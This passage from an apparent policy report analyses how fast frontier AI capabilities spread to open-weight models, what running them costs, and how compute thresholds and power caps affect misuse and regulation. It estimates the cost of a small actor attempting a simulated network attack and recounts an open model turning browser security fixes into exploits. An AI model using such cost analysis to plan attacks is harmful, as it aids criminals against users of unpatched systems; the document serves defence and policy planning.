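The leading companies include giants such as Amazon and Alibaba, but also Z.ai, which had revenue of only $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI. Z.ai's market value was $65 billion in July 2026, so it could raise far more money than its sales suggest. Efficiency has allowed well-funded start-ups to compete with much richer companies, which supports part of the case for faster spread. But it has not yet enabled small developers to train near-frontier models.

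Small developers can adapt published models but can't easily build their successors. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the full recipe for the training data.

The open frontier therefore depends on a few decisions to publish weights. On 3 December the lag was 93 days because Moonshot had published K3.1 Pro. If Moonshot had kept the weights private, the lag could have been as long as 177 days, which was Ergo's lag, unless another company's model scored between the two.

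### Whether companies will keep publishing

Companies that release open-weight models have sometimes kept later or stronger models closed. Meta's Llama models were the leading open-weight models in 2023 and 2024, but Epoch AI lists its Muse Spark, from April 2026, as available only through Meta's own service. Alibaba publishes many of its Qwen models but has kept some of the strongest, such as Qwen3-Max, closed. One possible reason is that a company behind the frontier gains users by giving a model away, but gives up more revenue by doing so once it could sell access at a good price.

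Other companies have moved toward open releases. OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025 while keeping GPT-5 closed, and Amazon published Ergo in December 2026. So open releases can continue after one company stops, as long as another company with a similar model sees an advantage in making them.

A company can also release a model that is less capable than its best one. Moonshot deliberately reduced K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits before releasing its weights (Maier, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). If this becomes common, open-weight models could fall further behind the frontier in dangerous skills while staying close to it in ordinary work. Moonshot also wrote its own licence for the model (Moonshot AI, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, download page). Licences can restrict what law-abiding companies do with a model, but they are unlikely to stop a criminal who has downloaded it.

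Governments could stop companies from publishing model weights. Mozilla reports that the US government debated a ban on open-weight models in the summer of 2026 but didn't impose one. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing new models reportedly doesn't cover open ones so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. China's policy may matter more. In August, eight of the ten models that handled the most text on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. A Chinese ban on publishing weights could stop most developers of the leading open models from releasing them at once.

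Under such a rule, people could keep the models they had already downloaded, but the lag would grow by a month every month. If nobody published anything better than K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model would be a year behind the public frontier by September 2027.

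## Whether smaller actors can afford to run capable models

Anyone can download a model that is a few months behind the frontier, but the server needed to run it rents for about $50 an hour. A small company can afford that, and someone with a single task can pay a hosting company much less to run the model for them. But small actors can't afford to keep thousands of copies running for weeks.

### What Kimi K3.1 Pro needs

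K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with more training, so it has the same number of parameters, 2.8 trillion. The chips have to hold all of them, although each token uses only 104 billion.

At 4 bits, or half a byte, per parameter, the weights should take up 1.4 terabytes. The released files take up 1.56 terabytes because Moonshot kept parts of the model at higher precision, according to Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026). Spheron, which rents out chips, recommends Nvidia's B300. Each B300 has 288 gigabytes of memory, and the chips come in servers of eight.

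| Precision | Memory for the weights (TB) | B300 chips | Power (kW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit, as released | 1.56 | 8 | 28 |
| 8-bit | 2.8 | 16 | 56 |
| 16-bit | 5.6 | 24 | 84 |

The power figures are based on 1.4 kilowatts per chip, Nvidia's rating for the version in its large racks, multiplied by 2.5, Epoch AI's factor to account for servers, networking and cooling. The smallest setup draws about as much power as 20 American homes do on average. Eight of the slightly older B200 chips have 25 gigabytes too little memory to hold the model, so a user would need 16 of them.

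Spheron ran K3.1 Pro on one server with eight B300 GPUs and sent it 64 requests at once. The server generated 2,073 tokens per second, or about 32 per second for each request. At the rent Spheron paid in early November, this cost $6.65 per million output tokens. Electricity is a small part of that, since a million tokens took about 3.8 kilowatt-hours, which would cost $0.60 at the average US household price.

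The server is this cheap per token only when it handles many requests at once, because chips spend much of their time reading weights from memory and requests processed together can share much of that work. A lone user gets faster output but pays for the whole machine. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) reports 118 tokens per second for a single user on 16 chips, or 370 with a small helper model that drafts tokens for K3 to check. At Spheron's mid-November rate for 16 B300s, even the faster setup would cost about $81 per million output tokens. Moonshot charges $10 for the same amount of output from K3.1 Pro, according to Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). So running the model privately saves money only for users with enough steady work for dozens of agents, though others may do it for secrecy.

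Older chips make this much worse. A user reported on Moonshot AI's download page that 16 H200s, which need about the same 28 kilowatts, generated 147 tokens per second across 54 requests, a fourteenth of Spheron's result. The H200 can't calculate directly with 4-bit numbers, so it has to convert them first. The user ran this test within days of K3's release, and total throughput was still rising as requests were added, so better settings would probably narrow the gap.

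Large companies also pay less for the same chip. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* puts the hourly cost of a B300 at $2.26 for the biggest cloud companies and $3.00 for retail customers. Spheron was charging $6.74 in November. Rents may have risen between the dates of the two sources, and Spheron warns that its rates can double in an afternoon. The provider can also take back Spheron's cheapest chips without notice. Each chip holds different experts, so losing one chip stops the whole model.

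### What fits on one graphics card

Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming card, has 32 gigabytes of memory, so K3.1 Pro would fill the memory of 49 such cards. One card can hold a model of up to about 40 billion parameters at reduced precision. It draws up to 575 watts, which any household socket can supply.

Epoch AI's latest estimate, from August 2025, is that the best models that can run on such a card match frontier models from 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, a 30-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3 scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in July 2025, one point above OpenAI's o1 in December 2024. Epoch AI warns that the lag in real use may be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks.

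The estimate is more than a year old, and the lag may have grown since. Osman (2026), in *The Desktop Frontier*, forecasts that one RTX 5090, a gaming card, will match GLM-5.2 in roughly 18 months. CAISI rates GLM-5.2 about level with GPT-5.2, so the card would reach that level at least two years after OpenAI did. Osman works on local AI, so he is unlikely to be pessimistic about it.

### How cheaper inference spreads access

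Most people who want a capable model don't need to own any of this hardware, because they can pay by the token. Epoch AI found that the price per token at a fixed level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. Better chips, better serving software, smaller models that match older models' scores, and savings in context memory like DeepSeek's all contribute to lower prices.

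Open weights add competition between hosts. Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens for K3 in July, then $10 for the better K3.1 Pro in October. The hosting company Doubleword also serves K3, and its *Kimi K3* lists the same $15 for immediate answers and $11.25 for customers who can wait. If Moonshot raised its prices or refused a customer, that customer could get K3 from another host, which isn't possible with a closed model that only its developer serves.

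The cheaper models are good enough for much ordinary work. Ameya Kanitkar, whose company Larridin measures how businesses use AI, told Osmonbekov that Chinese open-weight models handle about 75% of the engineering tasks Larridin tracks reasonably well, at a fifth of the cost of American ones. The American models are still better at the most complex tasks.

### Why longer runs favour richer users

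Test-time compute works in the other direction, because richer users can pay for more of it.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how larger token budgets affect agents' performance in *More compute, more capability*. Going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on software engineering benchmarks by about 25%. About 8% of the short hacking tasks in AISI's own suite were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. No model AISI tested completed The Last Ones, a simulated 20-hour attack on a company network, with a budget under 30 million tokens.

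AISI finds that an agent needs millions of tokens for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long one, so a small budget rules out the longest tasks first. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the length of hacking task that frontier models complete 80% of the time from about 2 hours to 14.

Using 20 times as many tokens allowed tasks seven times as long. If the relationship is a power law, task length grows as the token budget to the power of 0.65, and a user with a tenth of the budget is limited to tasks 4.5 times shorter. This is a bigger handicap than using an open-weight model. By Mozilla's figures, open-weight models' 4.4-month lag means tasks 1.74 times shorter. A user could offset that with about 2.3 times as many tokens, though in practice it would take more because AISI finds that older models gain less from extra tokens. Mozilla's figures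 also come from different tasks.

Extra attempts help too. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attempt has a p = 5% chance of success, a user who can afford 50 attempts has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. Another 50 attempts would raise that only to 99%, so a very rich user gains little more on any single task. Repeated attempts also help only if the user can recognise a success. AISI finds that more compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

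Even a large token budget for one task is cheap. At K3.1 Pro's price, 30 million tokens would cost $300 if all of them were output. The real figure would be far lower, because agents mostly reread earlier text. Solvimon's *Kimi K3 pricing vs the frontier* (2026) lists a price of $0.20 per million tokens for stored text. If 90% of the tokens were stored text and the rest were split evenly between new input and output, the run would cost about $23. A small actor could therefore afford to try The Last Ones with K3.1 Pro, though the model might not complete it.

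Time may be a bigger obstacle. Generating 30 million tokens one after another would take 11 days at 32 tokens per second and under a day at 370. Faster service costs more because each chip serves fewer users. SemiAnalysis finds that K3's tokens become about four times as expensive when each user is served at 200 tokens per second instead of 30.

### What a large fleet adds

The largest developers' main advantage is that they can do many more tasks at once. An eight-chip B300 server needs about 20 kilowatts of IT power, and Colossus 2 has 1,246 megawatts. A site that size filled with these servers could run about 4 million agents at Spheron's speed, compared with 64 on one server. If each task took 30 million output tokens, the single server would finish six a day and the site about 370,000.

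No company would use a whole site this way, because it also needs chips to train models and serve customers. But leading developers are using far more agents internally. Epoch AI finds that coding-agent use by OpenAI's researchers, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently been doubling about every month. A small developer could match one researcher's use for a while, but not the whole company's.

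A fleet of agents is most valuable when the work divides into many separate pieces, such as testing thousands of research ideas. It helps less when each step depends on the last, because adding agents can't speed up a single chain of reasoning.

### Running models under a power cap

A power cap would raise the price of hosted inference if demand kept growing. Demand was already growing much faster than supply in mid-2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). AI Tech Connect's *NVIDIA B300 Maths* reports that even without a cap, some providers raised the hourly rent for a B300 from about $5.00 to $9.16 in six months. At the speed Spheron measured, that increase would raise the cost of a million output tokens from $5.36 to $9.82.

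Higher prices would affect everyone, even companies that own their chips, because each token they use is one they can't sell. But the effect depends on how much someone uses. If the price of K3.1 Pro's output doubled to $20 per million tokens, the most expensive version of the 30-million-token run would cost $600 instead of $300. A company with 1,000 agents each writing 32 tokens per second all year would pay about $20 million instead of $10 million. The company might cut back, while someone who needed only the one run would probably still pay.

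A cap would also favour operators with new hardware. Converge Digest cites SemiAnalysis data in which Nvidia's GB300 racks do up to 50 times as much work per megawatt as its previous generation of chips. Nvidia argues that mixture-of-experts models on a fixed power budget suit large groups of linked chips better than small systems (Mitchell, 2026, *NVIDIA touts Blackwell's AI efficiency gains in racks*). Nvidia has an interest in this claim because it sells the large systems, but the H200 result above also supports it. Under a cap, more of the world's inference would probably move to big operators, and small actors would rent from them, as they would for training.

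The power cap would have little effect on someone running a model on a gaming card at home, or on a company running one on a single eight-chip server. The card doesn't need a data centre's grid connection, and the server could go almost anywhere with an industrial power supply.

### What depends on scale

The table separates uses that need one or a few good runs from those whose value grows with the number of runs.

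| | A few good runs are enough | More runs keep adding value |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful uses | Turning a published security fix into an attack; guiding a novice through key steps of making a weapon | Tailored fraud against millions of people; breaking into many networks that each need separate work |
| Ordinary uses | Fixing a program; analysing one set of data | Automating a company's work; AI research; searching all widely used software for flaws |

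The first kind of harm is already affordable. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. Each attack cost roughly $1,000. If a power cap tripled the price of tokens, an attack would cost roughly $3,000, which most criminals could still afford.

Some harms spread widely without much inference. An attacker can use the same Firefox exploit on every computer that hasn't installed the fix, so one successful run can produce many victims. Fraud that requires a separate conversation with each victim costs more with every target. A power cap would make that fraud more expensive, but it would also make it more expensive for defenders to find software flaws before attackers do.

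## What a shorter lag would change for misuse and regulation

The lag between the best models and widely available ones gives people time to prepare for misuse. If a leading developer finds that its new model can break into power companies' networks, defenders can work on securing those networks before a similar model becomes widely available. A shorter lag would leave them less time. The efficiency gains that help followers catch up would also weaken laws that apply only to models trained with a lot of compute.

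### How much time defenders have

Pilz and colleagues call the time between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious actors the critical period. It differs from the lag, because a developer has a model before releasing it and needs time to find out what the model can do:

time to prepare = time held before release + lag after release − time taken to find the danger and warn people

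Suppose a developer holds a model for 114 days before release, as Anthropic may have done with Fable 5, and open-weight models match it four months after release. If testers take the first two months of the hold to find the danger and warn people, defenders have nearly six months to prepare before open-weight models match the model. Halving the four-month lag would shorten that time by two months, though faster testing could recover some of it.

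Pilz and colleagues therefore want the largest developers, who usually reach new capabilities first, to test for dangerous ones and tell governments what they find. They also want these developers to use their stronger models to build defences before weaker models can do harm. A company may have little commercial reason to do this, so governments may have to pay for it.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time available an "adaptation buffer". It can start before any model has the capability, as soon as people can clearly see it coming. In early 2025, for example, OpenAI reported that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with making known biological threats, and Toner argued that work on defences should start then. Better forecasts lengthen the buffer by starting it earlier, and developers can extend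 it by keeping new models private for a while.

How to judge a power cap depends partly on how useful early forecasts are to defenders. In the earlier example, freezing only the leader's compute cuts the warning time from 2.4 years to about ten months, but the follower still gets the capability after 4.4 years. Defenders who need to study the leader's model to learn what to fix therefore lose a year and a half of preparation time, while those who can prepare from a forecast lose none. Capping both developers delays the follower to 6.1 years and slightly lengthens the warning time.

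### When warning time is enough

Advance warning helps most when defenders know what to fix and can fix it everywhere quickly. Software often meets both conditions. A developer can use a new model to search its own code, repair the flaws and send users an update before anyone else has a model that can find the same flaws.

In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) reports that the letter also said AI was giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses that had built up for years. Hospitals and water treatment plants can't always use these methods in time, because some of their equipment is hard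 to update or replace.

A published security fix can help attackers by revealing where the flaw is. GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks this way. Once an open-weight model can do this, users are exposed from the time a fix is published until they install it. More warning before GLM-5.3 appeared would have helped only if Mozilla had used the time to find more flaws or speed up its updates.

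Biological attacks are harder to defend against. A model that helps design a toxic agent may spread within months, while a treatment can take years to develop, and a stronger model may not help find one. Some other defences are faster and don't require a better model than the attacker's. Companies that make DNA to order can screen requests, and governments can stockpile protective equipment and watch for outbreaks.

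Defences can also have drawbacks that make people reluctant to use them. An AI system that protects a network may need permission to act without human approval, and one that looks for manipulation may have to read private messages.

Pilz and colleagues think governments may have to restrict a capability's spread, perhaps by suspending some kinds of research, if attackers have a lasting advantage or the model itself is uncontrollable. Even if the leading developer recognises such a model and keeps it private, efficiency gains would eventually let someone else build one.

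### The encryption weaknesses of December 2026

On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other government bodies announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. The three bodies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that researchers at each company had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods.

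Neither the government nor the companies named the affected algorithms. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects the public clues. One cryptography engineer inferred from the NSA's guidance that the target may be widely used 256-bit elliptic curves, which help secure web traffic. Security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a source that one such curve was "broken", but cryptographers use that word for attacks that may still be impractical. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough compute.

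Post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist future quantum computers, already offers a remedy. It uses different mathematics, and according to the joint statement, the weaknesses don't affect the US government's standards for it. But replacing the old systems takes a long time. The table combines the companies' own plans with dates from *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026).

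| Systems moving to post-quantum cryptography | Planned date | Months after the 2 December warning |
|---|---|---|
| New purchases for US national security systems | from 1 January 2027 | 1 |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's own systems | first half of 2027 | up to 7 |
| Google's systems | 2029 | 25–37 |
| US federal systems | 2030 | 37–49 |

If others could reproduce the findings in early March 2027, three months after the warning, almost all existing systems would still be vulnerable. With a six-month lag, Anthropic and OpenAI might have replaced their critical systems, but most other organisations would be years from finishing. The extra three months would matter mainly to organisations that had replaced their most sensitive systems first, as the standards agency NIST (2026) recommends.

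The real margin may be smaller. VandeHei reports that the companies and the government had been discussing the problem since the summer. If the lag began on 1 August, a three-month lag would have ended a month before the public warning, and a six-month lag would end in February 2027. Replacing a system also can't protect messages that an attacker has already recorded and can decrypt later. But Soghoian warns that a hurried replacement could cost far more than a planned one and take important systems down.

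There are also good reasons to expect these findings to spread more slowly than ordinary capabilities. Most estimates of the lag count from a model's release and are based on performance on familiar tasks. Here the models are unreleased, so followers can't distill from them, and open-weight models tend to do worse on unfamiliar problems. If an attack needed a lot of compute, most people who learned how it worked still couldn't carry it out.

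But the findings could also spread much faster than model weights. A model's weights take up over a terabyte, while a mathematical method might fit in a few pages that someone could steal or leak. VandeHei reports that US intelligence officials feared China would steal the work. Two companies had already found weaknesses separately, and a third group now knows that there is something to find. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*) argues that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay within a few laboratories or one country. She supports careful disclosure but not slower research.

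An average lag of four to six months is a poor guide to this case, because a foreign intelligence agency might already have the method while criminals might not be able to use it for years.

Some findings are better published than kept secret. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described improved attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a weakened version of a common cipher. The attacks affected no system in use, so publishing them helped cryptographers without exposing anyone. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought this was an ideal time for AI to become good at such work because the world was already choosing new algorithms.

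### How efficiency weakens compute thresholds

Several laws use training compute to decide which models need extra oversight. Developers can calculate this figure before training starts, but they can test what a model does only afterwards. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer then has to evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set their thresholds at 10²⁶ FLOP.

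A fixed compute threshold becomes less useful as the compute needed for a given capability falls. Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. The table shows how soon someone could reproduce that capability while staying below each threshold.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Below 10²⁶ after | Below 10²⁵ after |
|---|---|---|
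| 2.8-fold | 19 months | 46 months |
| 6-fold | 11 months | 26 months |
| 10-fold | 8 months | 20 months |
| 16-fold | 7 months | 17 months |

Some capable models already fall below regulatory compute thresholds. DeepSeek's V4-Pro roughly matches GPT-5 with a seventh of the compute, and its pretraining took an estimated 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is just under the European threshold, though later training stages may have pushed the total over it. V4-Pro and GPT-5 are both under the American threshold, and Anthropic's Kaplan reports that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 are too.

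Distillation makes the count even less informative. The EU includes the compute used to generate training data, but not the compute used to train the teacher model. In the earlier example, generating 400 billion tokens took only 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP.

A power cap would make the problem worse because followers' training runs would grow more slowly and take longer to reach a fixed compute threshold. Without a cap, a follower that starts at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and doubles its compute every year reaches 10²⁶ in 2.3 years. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, each operation is then worth 64 of today's. Under a cap, with compute growing only 1.4-fold a year, the follower takes 4.8 years to reach the threshold. Even if the cap slowed algorithmic progress to 2.7-fold a year, each operation would then be worth about 115 of today's. The follower could therefore build a considerably more capable model before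 the law applied to it.

### Ways to repair the rules

The simplest response is to lower the threshold. The European Commission can already change its threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, and Anthropic has proposed 10²⁵ instead of 10²⁶ for rules on large developers. But a threshold that keeps covering the same capability as the compute it needs falls will regulate more and more people. If that compute falls tenfold a year, a threshold that starts at 10²⁶ has to drop to 10²³ after three years. At the rental price used earlier, a run of that size costs about $190,000, so the law would cover many university departments.

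Toner explains this by separating rules for the frontier from rules for a fixed capability. A rule for the frontier can use a compute threshold that rises as the largest training runs grow, and only a few companies will ever be above it. But the threshold has to keep falling if the rule is meant to keep a fixed capability from terrorists. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less uranium every year, until inspectors have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* notes that nuclear controls were at least somewhat enforceable because enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck.

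Regulators could also regulate models by what they can do. Under the EU's law, the Commission can designate a model below the compute line as a systemic risk based on factors such as its capabilities or number of users. This deals directly with efficient and distilled models. But regulators have to know that a model exists before they can test it, and a test with too small a token budget may miss what an attacker with more money could get from it. Regulators could keep a low compute line to decide which models need a quick test and apply the expensive duties only to those that do badly.

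Laws can also regulate large developers as organisations. In California, only frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million have to publish a safety framework. Company-wide rules can cover private models, internal use and many small training runs, which a per-model limit may miss. Pilz and colleagues add that oversight of large computing clusters would help governments respond when a company deploys a dangerous model at scale. A government enforcing a power cap would already be metering those clusters.

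But dangerous open-weight models can come from small companies. Z.ai, which made GLM-5.3, had revenue of $105 million in 2025, far below California's revenue threshold. Rules for large developers help find new dangers early, but they can't stop existing capabilities from spreading.

### What wider access is good for

A longer lag gives defenders more time, but it also delays everyone else's access to useful capabilities. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that controlling how AI spreads blocks beneficial uses as well as harmful ones, and gets harder as the number of developers grows. It recommends more work on reducing the harm from capabilities that do spread.

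Faster spread has the benefit of more competition, among others, since customers can switch between companies that offer similar models. Pilz and colleagues also expect individuals and small research groups to try uses that companies would ignore, because these groups have broader interests.

Safety research can also improve, because a researcher with a model's weights can examine how it works inside, retrain it and let others repeat the experiment. Someone studying a closed model depends on its developer for access, and the developer can withhold results, as Anthropic did when it redacted much of METR's evidence. Pilz and colleagues would instead give selected researchers controlled access to the weights. That avoids an irreversible release, but the developer still influences who gets access.

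Wider access also limits how much power a leader can gain. During a long lag, a single company or government may be the only one able to find certain weaknesses, and outsiders have to trust it to fix them rather than exploit them. Soghoian raises this concern about the encryption findings. Nobody outside the classified world knows whether the NSA had already found the same weaknesses and kept them secret for its own use, and Soghoian argues that people outside the intelligence agencies should have a say in whether such weaknesses are kept secret.

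Most of these benefits don't depend on releasing the most dangerous skills. Moonshot reduced K3.1 Pro's ability to write exploits before publishing its weights, and people can still use the model for other work. If such changes are hard to reverse, developers could delay a few dangerous capabilities without delaying everything else. Otherwise, with each release they will have to choose between giving defenders more time and giving everyone else a better model.
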